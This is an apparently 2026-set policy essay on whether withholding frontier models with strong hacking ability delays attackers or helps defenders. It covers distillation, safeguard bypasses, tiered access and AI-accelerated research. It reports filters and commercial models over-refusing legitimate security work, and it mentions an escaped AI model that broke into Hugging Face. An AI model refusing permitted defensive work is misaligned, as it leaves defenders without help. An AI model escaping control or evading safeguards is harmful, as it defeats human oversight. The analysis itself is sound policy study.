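Attackers can get an ability without waiting for another lab to develop it independently, because a lab can use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a more capable one. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the poor hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit the accusation. A plausible reason for those results is that the public Claude models block hacking requests, so an imitator could collect few examples of hacking from them.

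If distillation is important, limiting access could lengthen the lag, because competitors can't train on the outputs of a model they can't query. Most estimates of the lag come from a period when the best models were publicly available, so they might understate the delay for a model that its developer withholds. But Moonshot's hacking results improved greatly within three months. Either it found another source of training data, or improving its model's general programming and reasoning skills also made it better at hacking.

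Theft of the weights would end the delay immediately for the thief, but it might not for anyone else, since a government that stole a model would probably keep it secret. Unauthorised use of a hosted model is less serious because the developer can cut it off. Ferren says in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that reports of unauthorised access to restricted models were one of the two reasons for the June directive. A short list of approved customers gives a thief fewer accounts to exploit, but it makes each customer on the list a more attractive target.

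The first comparable model came from a rival company. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI considers both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. By July, four publicly available closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. But AISI and CAISI tested these American models with their safeguards off, while the public gets them with the safeguards on. For an attacker who cannot bypass the safeguards, a rival's hosted model is a much worse substitute than an open-weight one.

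### Was there anything to protect in June?

The government feared that users could disable Fable 5's guardrails and reach the full abilities of Mythos 5, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*. Anthropic answered that every other model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration behind the complaint. Both could be right, because models that can all reproduce an easy exploit may still differ on harder ones.

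The tests published in July give the government's concern some support. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June, "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models, and it was behind even Opus 4.8. A complete bypass of Fable 5 would therefore have given attackers abilities they could not yet download. But the public evidence shows only the limited bypass that Amazon's researchers reported.

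Many security experts thought the directive was pointless because other models would soon catch up. Bruce Schneier expected them to match Mythos and Fable within months, with open-source models taking slightly longer. He was roughly right, and others had made similar predictions in April. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries warned of AI that could cripple governments and businesses within "months". Withholding a model today can still be useful even if a substitute is likely in several months, especially if defenders use the time.

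Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 four to five months after Mythos 5 launched, so even an indefinite ban could have delayed attackers who use open-weight models by at most about that long. The actual controls lasted 18 days. Their main security benefit was probably giving Anthropic time to train its new classifier, and it is unclear whether the company needed to switch the model off to do that.

### What the 2026 restrictions delayed

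The table dates each route from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Route to a comparable hacking ability | Time after 7 April | Who could use it for attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | As soon as the theft succeeds | The thief |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 days | People who can bypass its safeguards |
| Fable 5 | 2 months | People who can bypass its safeguards |
| GLM-5.3 | 5 to 6 months | Anyone who can run it or rent it |
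| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 7 months | Anyone who can run it or rent it |

For ordinary criminals, who can use a downloaded model but lack the skill to get past a closed model's safeguards reliably, the delay was about five to seven months. The figure is a range because Anthropic's researchers consider GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview, but Lee and Barry's estimate suggests that it may be slightly weaker. Skilled attackers who can get past those safeguards may have waited only weeks for some of the same abilities.

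The delay for governments is the hardest to estimate. A state with a large hacking force may have stolen a model or built one in secret, and it already has experts who can do much of what Mythos Preview does. A strong model would still let those experts attack more targets. Chinese laboratories may also have had their models for some time before publishing the weights, so Chinese agencies could have used them before everyone else.

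Open models' lag of four to ten months behind closed ones in overall ability is only a rough guide to their lag in biology, because few tests compare the two on dangerous biological tasks. It is also unclear how much a malicious user would gain from the newer model during those months.

Future delays could be longer or shorter. Z.ai's two-week pause and Moonshot's removal of hacking data suggest that Chinese developers have become more cautious, and they could decide to stop publishing their strongest models. American rules have little direct influence on that decision. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews so far do not cover open models. If Z.ai or Moonshot publishes a model that matches the American frontier at launch, restricting the American models would no longer delay attackers.

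## Can limiting access to trusted users help defenders more than attackers?

Giving the strongest models only to trusted defenders works if the defenders fix their systems before attackers get similarly strong models. This partly happened in 2026. Software makers found thousands of serious flaws in their own products and fixed many of them. But by November, open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and most defenders never got the strongest model.

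### Who gets a substitute first?

A restriction can backfire if attackers get around it sooner than defenders do. An intelligence agency can steal the weights or pay a middleman for access, while a hospital's IT department will probably wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this risk mathematically.

When a developer withholds an AI model, everyone else looks for a substitute. If well-resourced attackers find one at a rate of *a* per year and defenders at a rate of *d*, their average waits are 1/*a* and 1/*d* years. Commey uses rates of 0.95 and 0.70, so attackers wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17.

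The next step is to add up how long each side has the capability, with later years counting for less. If the discount rate is *r*, someone who has the capability from the start and keeps it forever gets a total of 1/*r* years. Someone who gets it after *T* years has e^(−*rT*)/*r*. Averaging over all the possible waiting times gives:

- attackers' discounted time = *a* / (*r* × (*a* + *r*))
- defenders' discounted time = *d* / (*r* × (*d* + *r*))

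With an illustrative discount rate of 5%, attackers get 0.95 / (0.05 × 1.00) = 19.0 discounted years of the capability and defenders get 0.70 / (0.05 × 0.75) = 18.7, about a third of a year less. If the developer had released the model to everyone on the first day, both would have had 20 years, so the restriction took 1 year from attackers and 1.33 from defenders.

The size of the gap depends on the discount rate. Commey's baseline of 35% gives much less weight to the future and shrinks the gap to 0.18 years, or about two months. But the discount rate never changes which side is ahead. Both formulas increase with the rate of finding a substitute, so restriction gives attackers more time with the capability exactly when *a* is greater than *d*.

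Nobody has measured *a* or *d*. Commey chose these values only as an illustration, and also assumed that the two sides search independently. In 2026 the most important substitutes were open-weight models, released five to seven months after Mythos Preview. Each became available to both sides on the same day, so *a* and *d* may be nearly equal for an ordinary criminal and an ordinary security team. Attackers can still get ahead by methods that defenders won't use, such as theft. They may also have better hardware than a small defender. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so a small hospital could download the model but not run it on its own machines.

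### Why attackers' advantage does not justify release

Even if attackers find substitutes faster, releasing the AI model could make things worse. Commey's model includes a third group, opportunistic attackers, who have few ways to find a substitute, such as a small fraud gang that would use a strong AI model if it were free but would never steal one.

Suppose the developer withholds the model for a year. By then, well-resourced attackers have a 61% chance of having found a substitute, defenders have a 50% chance, and the fraud gang's chance is close to zero. Releasing the model on the first day would have increased access most for the gang, raising its chance of having the model or a substitute by nearly 100 percentage points, compared with 50 for defenders and 39 for well-resourced attackers.

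These percentage points also differ in value. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender with the same model still has to find the flaws, write the fixes and install them everywhere. The developer also cannot recall model weights once they are published.

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window, open weights with safeguards, and minimally restricted open weights. With the baseline inputs, the defender-first window ranks slightly ahead of safeguarded open weights, and controlled access is third. Commey then tested 2,048 other combinations of inputs. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and minimally restricted open weights in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on which combinations Commey chose to test. When Commey widened the input ranges,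 controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations, almost level with safeguarded open weights.

The model therefore cannot settle which policy a government should choose, but it shows which facts matter. It also leaves out the option at the centre of the 2026 disputes, a hosted AI model that anyone can use and that blocks dangerous requests. Releasing such a model is easier to justify than publishing weights because the developer can withdraw it.

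### When does a defender-first window work?

A head start helps defenders only if their protection is in place before attackers have the capability. According to Commey, defenders must finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release at the end of the restricted-access window.

Suppose defenders finish deploying protection at a rate of *m* per year and the window lasts *w* years. The probability density of their finishing at time *t* is *m* × e^(−*mt*). The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−*at*). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment in the window gives:

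chance that the window works = *m*/(*m* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *a*)*w*))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window never closed. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. If defenders take three months on average (*m* = 4), the chance that a three-month window works is 0.81 × 0.71, or about 57%.

The table keeps attackers at 0.95 per year and varies the other two numbers.

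| Average time to deploy protection | Three-month window | Six-month window | Window that never closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (*m* = 4) | 57% | 74% | 81% |
| About 5 months (*m* = 2.5, Commey's baseline) | 42% | 60% | 72% |
| 12 months (*m* = 1) | 20% | 32% | 51% |

In a short window, the defenders' speed matters more than the attackers'. If attackers found substitutes in six months on average instead of thirteen, the 57% would fall only to 52%. If defenders took a year instead of three months, it would fall to 20%. A developer may therefore gain more by helping people install fixes than by guarding the model more closely.

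The formula describes one typical defender who has access. It does not cover systems that the chosen defenders do not protect, and it assumes that none of these defenders leaks the model.

### What Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing is the best-documented example of giving defenders access first. Its partners verified at least 129,000 software flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's scans of open-source projects added 5,500 by October, and people had so far rated more than 33,000 of all these as critical or high severity. Anthropic surveyed only some of its partners to get the figures and thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

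Partners found these flaws but may not have fixed them all. Some acted quickly. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the better model may not explain the whole difference. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

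Fixing open-source software went more slowly. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found there. The May counts of reports and patches come from a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
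| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

These numbers give a rough ceiling for *m*. On 22 May, 1,499 of the reported flaws had no patch. Over about the next five months, maintainers produced 532 patches. Even if every patch was for a flaw reported before 22 May, they would have fixed only 35% of the backlog. That corresponds to an *m* of about 1 per year, the bottom row of the earlier table, where a three-month window works about 20% of the time.

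The real rate could be higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some reports did not describe a genuine flaw. But a patch protects nobody until people install it, and in the meantime attackers can use it to build an exploit, as researchers did with Firefox fixes.

Anthropic's estimate of patching speed was much more optimistic, but it probably leaves out bugs that were still unpatched. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, which would make *m* about 26 and a three-month window almost certain to work. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported by then.

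The bottleneck was the human work of reporting and patching flaws. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of them on to maintainers. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without the same independent check. Some maintainers had already asked it to slow down in May because they needed more time to write patches. Businesses fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security tool patched over 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. The severity of those flaws is unclear, but the comparison suggests that control over the code can matter more than access to the strongest model.

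### Were the flaws worth the attention?

Critics doubt the quality of the findings as well as the pace of the fixes. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has been comparing Anthropic's claims with public records since April. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers may sometimes underrate flaws in their own work, but a gap this large suggests that Anthropic's early counts of serious flaws were too high.

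Anthropic's records are also inconsistent. Its dashboard showed 421 patches in September and 629 in November. Its separate public ledger of individual findings listed 202 fixes in September and 217 in November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The same analysis found that more than 1,600 findings were now marked as duplicates, up from two. The longer a finding goes unreported, the more likely somebody else will report it first. Maintainers of curl, a tool many programs use to transfer data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer open-source scanner and confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

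In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier called the launch a "fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic has a good reason to keep them secret. That reason doesn't apply to totals, such as how many flaws each group of partners has fixed.

VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and found evidence of attackers exploiting only two. Defenders may have used their head start to fix the others before anyone exploited them. Most of the flaws may instead have been of little use to attackers, or attacks may have gone unnoticed. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how often attackers exploit similar flaws found without the model.

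### Who was left out?

Only about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview even after Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June. The case for such a short list is that a few organisations write software that almost everyone uses. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a dentist in Leeds benefits without using the model. But the dentist must still install the update, and Microsoft will not fix the booking system that a local contractor wrote for the practice.

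A developer can also protect people by running its model for them instead of giving them access, as Anthropic does when it scans open-source projects. The developer doesn't have to vet users, but maintainers are left with many reports to check and can't control how fast they arrive.

SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that, after the June directive, more than 100 cybersecurity leaders and experts signed a letter urging the government not to block Fable. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* names Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, among the recipients. Joe Levy, who runs the security firm Sophos and signed the letter, wrote separately that defenders need the most capable models to find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

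Not all the signatories opposed regulation. *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement by AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts that countries have a right to regulate their companies and asks for a "more grounded and transparent process".

In reply to the letter, Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the directive, criticised some signatories for playing down Mythos' ability to attack after earlier describing it as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, replied that the letter contradicted itself. He pointed out that Glasswing would keep Mythos' hacking abilities from most defenders even if the government backed down.

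Korman's objection is strong. Lifting the directive would return Mythos 5 only to organisations that Anthropic had already chosen. Everyone else would get back Fable 5, which passed hacking requests to Opus 4.8, a model they could still use. A security team outside Glasswing therefore lost a better coding assistant in June, but probably not much help with finding flaws. The letter is more persuasive about how the government acted, because a restriction imposed without notice or published reasons leaves defenders no time to arrange a substitute.

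### How to divide users into tiers

Security researchers use the term *differential access* for arrangements that give defenders better access than attackers. For low-risk abilities, a developer can open the model to everyone and help defenders who lack the money or skills to use it. For riskier ones, it can check who the users are and limit what each may do. For the most dangerous, it can give access only to a few defenders. How much access a user should get depends on how dangerous the model is, how well the user can protect it and how many other people rely on that user's work.

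Glasswing was close to the strict end of the range. Anthropic's newer scheme covers more of it, and the company's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), sets out three tiers.

| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
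| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals may have to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie, and organisations give their business registration number. Applicants for the upper two tiers must also confirm that they run background checks on staff and control the devices they use. All participants must let Anthropic retain data to look for misuse, unless their organisation already has an exemption.

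Identity checks help because a criminal who has to give a real name may not apply, and is easier to catch if they do. But the checks are much weaker evidence of what someone will do later than of who they are, and an attacker can steal an approved user's login. So the scheme also limits the number of users, makes them replace access keys often and monitors what they ask.

The safeguards differ sharply between access tiers. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Hacker News. For users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

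Anthropic intends Defense Access to exclude offensive work, so the tier can still be useful even if it blocks many tasks. But defenders often have to attack their own systems to learn whether a flaw is real. A firm with the right certificates can get almost everything the model offers, while an independent bug hunter cannot apply for anything higher than Defense Access, however good her record is.

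### Filters and their false alarms

Most users never apply for trusted access, so filters determine what they can do. Because attackers are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests come from attackers, and a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It would block 99 requests from attackers and 999 harmless ones. Wrongful blocking affects security work most, because a defender studying an attack pastes in the same code that an attacker would write.

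Hugging Face ran into this problem in July while investigating the break-in by an escaped AI model. According to Commey, its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder with leading commercial models, which refused requests containing real attack commands. The team then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive material away from outside companies. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, and nobody tested whether they would have done the work better than GLM-5.2.

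This case partly contradicts the idea that defenders are slow to find substitutes. Hugging Face found one during an emergency, but few organisations have its expertise or hardware. Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders keep a vetted model of their own in reserve. Commey suggests an emergency mode that a provider unlocks for identified responders on a particular case, with records reviewed afterwards. A two-day wait for approval is reasonable for a researcher planning next month's work but far too long for a hospital whose systems are under attack.

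Verification is quick for some users. AppSec Santa (2026) describes Anthropic's system blocking a researcher in the morning and approving them in the afternoon. In April, OpenAI also restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders.

Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still be wrongly refused. Such refusals do less damage when users can see them. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic notified users if it switched a request about hacking or biology to Opus 4.8, but not if it switched a request because its filter suspected distillation. A researcher comparing models could therefore have unknowingly recorded Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that AI researchers objected, and that Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later.

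### Who writes the rules, and who gains from them?

Anthropic publishes what evidence applicants to its tiers must provide, so a firm can find out what it lacks and apply again after seven days. The company can still narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. By contrast, government officials showed their framework for reviewing new models to selected technology companies in August, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from more than 25 groups on the left and right asking the White House to publish the framework. A large company that has read it can prepare its next model to meet it, while a start-up that hasn't must guess what it requires.

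Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing the exact hacking tests would let developers train their models to score low on them. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the deadlines, the types of evidence they want and how to appeal.

Published rules can favour established firms too. A small security-testing company without a recognised accreditation can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, has at least two testers with professional certificates, and can show a recent report, contract or client reference. These requirements are a sensible way to keep out criminals who set up a company to get access, but they also exclude skilled testers who have just started a legitimate one. Firms also cannot yet use the programme to sell products that let customers give the model their own instructions, which is the kind of product a start-up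 might want to build.

Access can also give some security companies an advantage over their competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security to other businesses, were among Glasswing's launch partners, and Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits. A rival without the model had to compete with firms that could use it for months at little or no cost. Axios describes the AI companies as a new centre of power in cybersecurity for this reason.

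AI companies' own interests may push them to restrict access too much or too little. In Commey's analysis, a laboratory profits from controlled access through subscriptions and customers' dependence on it, even when the restriction brings no security benefit. It doesn't bear the harm from flaws that excluded defenders fail to fix. But it doesn't bear all the harm from a reckless release either, so a company eager for market share could open access to a model too early. These incentives are a reason to have someone other than the seller check whether the restriction is still needed, though they don't prove that Anthropic chose wrongly in April.

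People who are refused access may also turn to unmonitored tools. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restriction without a supervised alternative pushes use into informal channels. The paper cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned public AI tools. Those employees were getting around their employers' rules, which is easier than getting around a developer's. Still, a determined user can easily switch to the open-weight models of late 2026. A developer that turns away a legitimate researcher also loses its chance to notice if that person's account is later stolen.

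The Stimson Center argues that efforts to keep strong models from attackers draw money and attention away from patching and other basic defences. It points out that the Trump administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027. Nothing suggests that access restrictions caused the proposed cut, and a government can restrict models and pay for patching at the same time. But given how few open-source flaws had patches by November, money for maintainers would probably have made defenders' head start more useful. Anthropic announced $4 million in direct donations to open-source security groups at the launch, 4% of the value of the credits it offered for using the model.

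Another proposal, in *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), would require developers to publish a small version of each frontier model they release, with 0.5 to 5% as many parameters, within one to three months. The paper estimates that making an 8-billion-parameter version costs about $93,000, and cites experiments in which safety techniques developed on small models also worked on larger ones. Small versions could help academics who can't get into a trusted-access programme to study how frontier models behave. They would do little for a security team that needs the full model to find flaws, and if a small version could find them too, publishing it would give attackers the same ability.

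## Does keeping frontier models at home give a country an advantage?

A country that keeps its best AI models to itself probably gains little economically, because the countries that pulled ahead in the past were the ones that used new technologies most widely. It could gain more if strong models speed up the research that produces their successors. An outside investigation concluded in November 2026 that models were probably already speeding up this research at Anthropic. Faster research is a reason to keep models from rival laboratories, but a poor reason to keep them from allies or the foreign engineers who help build them.

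### Ding's theory of how countries pull ahead

The fullest argument for the importance of wide use is *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding thinks a country becomes the leading economic power by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. Earlier scholars mostly thought it did so by dominating the fastest-growing new industry, such as cotton textiles or chemicals, and earning high profits until others caught up. Ding calls such an industry a "leading sector".

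Ding tests the two theories by their predictions. If dominating a new industry matters most, the gains should come early, mostly in that industry, and go to the country with the best inventions. If wide use matters most, the gains should take decades, show up in most industries, and go to the country that used the technology most, whoever invented it.

| Industrial revolution | Strongest in new inventions or industries | Widest use of the general-purpose technology | Result |
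|---|---|---|---|
| First | Britain in cotton textiles, with many major inventions coming from France | Britain, in iron machinery and mechanisation | Britain became the leading economy |
| Second (about 1870–1914) | Germany in chemicals | United States, in machine tools and interchangeable parts | The United States overtook Britain |
| Third (late twentieth century) | Japan in consumer electronics and some chip components | United States, in computers | The United States stayed ahead |

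The British case is the least clear of the three, because Britain led in cotton as well as in mechanisation. The American case fits Ding's theory better, since the best American chemistry students were going to Germany for doctorates while American factories became the most productive in the world.

Ding explains the differences mainly by how many people had the right technical skills. "It is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most," he writes, as quoted in *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview by EIG, an American economic policy group. British workers had better average technical knowledge than the French, partly because mechanics' institutes held evening lectures. The United States expanded mechanical engineering programmes at public universities across the country, not only at elite ones. Japan concentrated its software training in a few centres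 of excellence and had too few software engineers, while American universities could adapt their own courses and attracted students from abroad.

He also looked at a larger group of countries and found some evidence that those with better software-engineering education adopted computers more widely. This supports the claim that skills help a technology spread, but not the claim that its spread makes a country the leading power, which rests mostly on the three historical cases.

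In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Ding also cites the Soviet Union as a warning against judging countries by their research. It had large numbers of scientists and launched Sputnik, but its planned economy did not spread computers widely, and its productivity stagnated.

### What the critics say

Three cases are a small sample, and critics can explain some of them differently. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, contains most of the objections. In one review, David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because its population was too small. By his figures, Japan would have needed three times the American output per person to match the American economy in size.

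Ding answers that a great power needs an economy that is both large and efficient. In the early 1990s Japan's total output reached 71% of America's and its output per person about 85%, so Japan was a real challenger. Population may explain why Japan's economy stayed smaller, but not why its productivity stopped catching up after coming within 5 to 10% of the American level. Slow computerisation could explain that, as could Japan's fiscal and monetary policies, which Ding accepts were also relevant.

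Another problem, which Daniel Drezner points out, is that the theory is of little use to governments if nobody can recognise a general-purpose technology until it has succeeded. Ding replies that patents give early clues. For example, patents that cite machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of fields than those that cite biotechnology patents.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen similarly object that Ding does not say in advance which kinds of skills training will work. Ding concedes this, but says effective systems have always spread engineering knowledge. This is a weakness because a theory that identifies good training by its results is hard to prove wrong.

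Ding claims less than some of his readers do. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he says the book does not try to explain everything about Britain's rise. He examines how technology helped Britain lead, if technology was the main cause. Coal, trade and empire could have mattered more without contradicting him.

The theory can also support restricting access, because if wide use makes countries powerful, a country could try to stop a technology from spreading in a rival's economy. Ding doubts that this works, because no single country can monopolise a field as broad as AI. Getting the newest model four to ten months late would also matter little to a rival that spends years reorganising its firms around AI.

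### How fast does AI have to improve for a lead to matter?

Ding expects AI to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. In the EIG interview in December 2024, he said others could reasonably think AI was different because it might help build better AI, but that companies would still have to reorganise and people would still have to monitor the systems. Models have improved greatly since then, but most firms still use them lightly, as Ding would expect.

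His conclusion depends on how fast models improve as well as how fast they are adopted. Suppose a country's gain from AI is the quality of its models times the share of work it uses them for. Country A always has the newest models and uses them for 20% of its work. Country B gets each model late but uses it for 30%. A gains more than B only if models become more than 1.5 times as good during the delay.

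| How fast models improve | Lead that A needs to match B |
|---|---|
| 9% a year, roughly the rate in Merali's experiment with professionals | Almost 5 years |
| 30% a year | 18 months |
| Twice as good each year | 7 months |
| Four times as good each year | 3.5 months |

At the first two rates, today's lead over open-weight models is far too short to make up for narrower use, but at the last rate it could be long enough. Most people who favour keeping models at home expect a rate close to the last one, because they think AI will speed up its own development.

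### When AI speeds up AI research

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, spent months investigating how fast AI development is accelerating at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

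Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR says much of the evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way. The redactions also show that Anthropic considers its research methods an advantage worth protecting.

Forecasters took the report seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calculate that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise, five months ahead of their own "AI 2027" scenario. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working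 without AI. In August, the most bullish of them had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%.

Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. She notes that under a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds, superintelligence would arrive within a year.

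We can be much less sure that the acceleration will feed on itself than that it has begun. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a loop in which better models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the METR report is strong evidence for the first step. The second step is less certain because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A twofold speed-up without a visible shortage of chips rules out the most pessimistic views of how much computing power limits research, but chips could still hold research back later.

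AI also remains weak at some of the work that matters in research. In METR's earlier tests, the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long people take, doubled about every four months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. If choosing what to study remains a human job, research may speed up less than the progress in coding suggests.

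### Can a six-month lead grow?

Even if research speeds up, the follower may stay the same number of months behind. Suppose a leading country is six months ahead, and its progress becomes twice as fast when its models reach a certain level. The follower's progress will also become twice as fast six months later, when its own models reach that level. The table measures the gap between them in months of progress at the old speed.

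| Months after the leader's first speed-up | Speed never changes | Speed doubles once | Speed doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 18 | 6 | 12 | 48 |

In every column, the follower reaches each level exactly six months after the leader. But in the last column, the leader makes more and more progress in six months, so its models become far stronger than the follower's. A lead may therefore still matter, even though AISI found that the lag in hacking ability, measured in months, has stayed about the same.

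The example assumes that both countries develop AI in the same way and at the same speed. The follower could catch up faster, because copying is usually easier than inventing. It could also fall further behind if research needs chips it cannot buy.

Keeping a model from foreign customers does little to help the leading country directly, since a laboratory can sell its model while also using it for research. The benefit comes from slowing rivals, who could otherwise train on the model's answers or use it to write their own research code. If research labour limits progress, denying rivals the model could matter a great deal. If chips are the limit, as Davidson thinks possible, chip controls would do more, and banning foreign chatbot users would do very little.

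### The case for denying rivals

In a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for keeping advanced chips from China. He thought a temporary American lead might become a lasting one because AI systems could help build better systems. Controls on Chinese competitors also help Anthropic commercially, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, sets out a fuller plan modeled on nuclear policy. They want governments to track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and make developers check who their customers are, mainly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue groups. Governments would also use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

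Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state close to building AI that would let it dominate rival great powers should expect those rivals to sabotage the project, for example by cyberattack. They call this form of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". The threat works only if rivals can tell how close a project is and can do lasting damage to it, and neither is certain. But if the argument is right, a growing lead is dangerous as well as valuable, because a government that openly tries to monopolise the best models may provoke an attack on its data centres.

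Military and intelligence uses fit Ding's theory less well than economic ones, because they can require only a few hundred specialists. RUSI mentions reports that AI models supported the American operation to take Nicolás Maduro out of Venezuela, a use that didn't require factories to reorganise.

Leicht describes another way an intelligence agency can benefit from early access to a new model. If the agency keeps a stock of secret software flaws, it can learn which of them the model can find and use those before anyone fixes them. This conflicts with a defender-first window, which exists to get the same flaws fixed. The agency benefits from a lead of a few weeks, which an early government review can provide without any permanent limit on customers. Over longer periods, armies also need trained people and working supply systems to use AI widely, so broad adoption matters for them too.

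### Selling to the world or arming competitors

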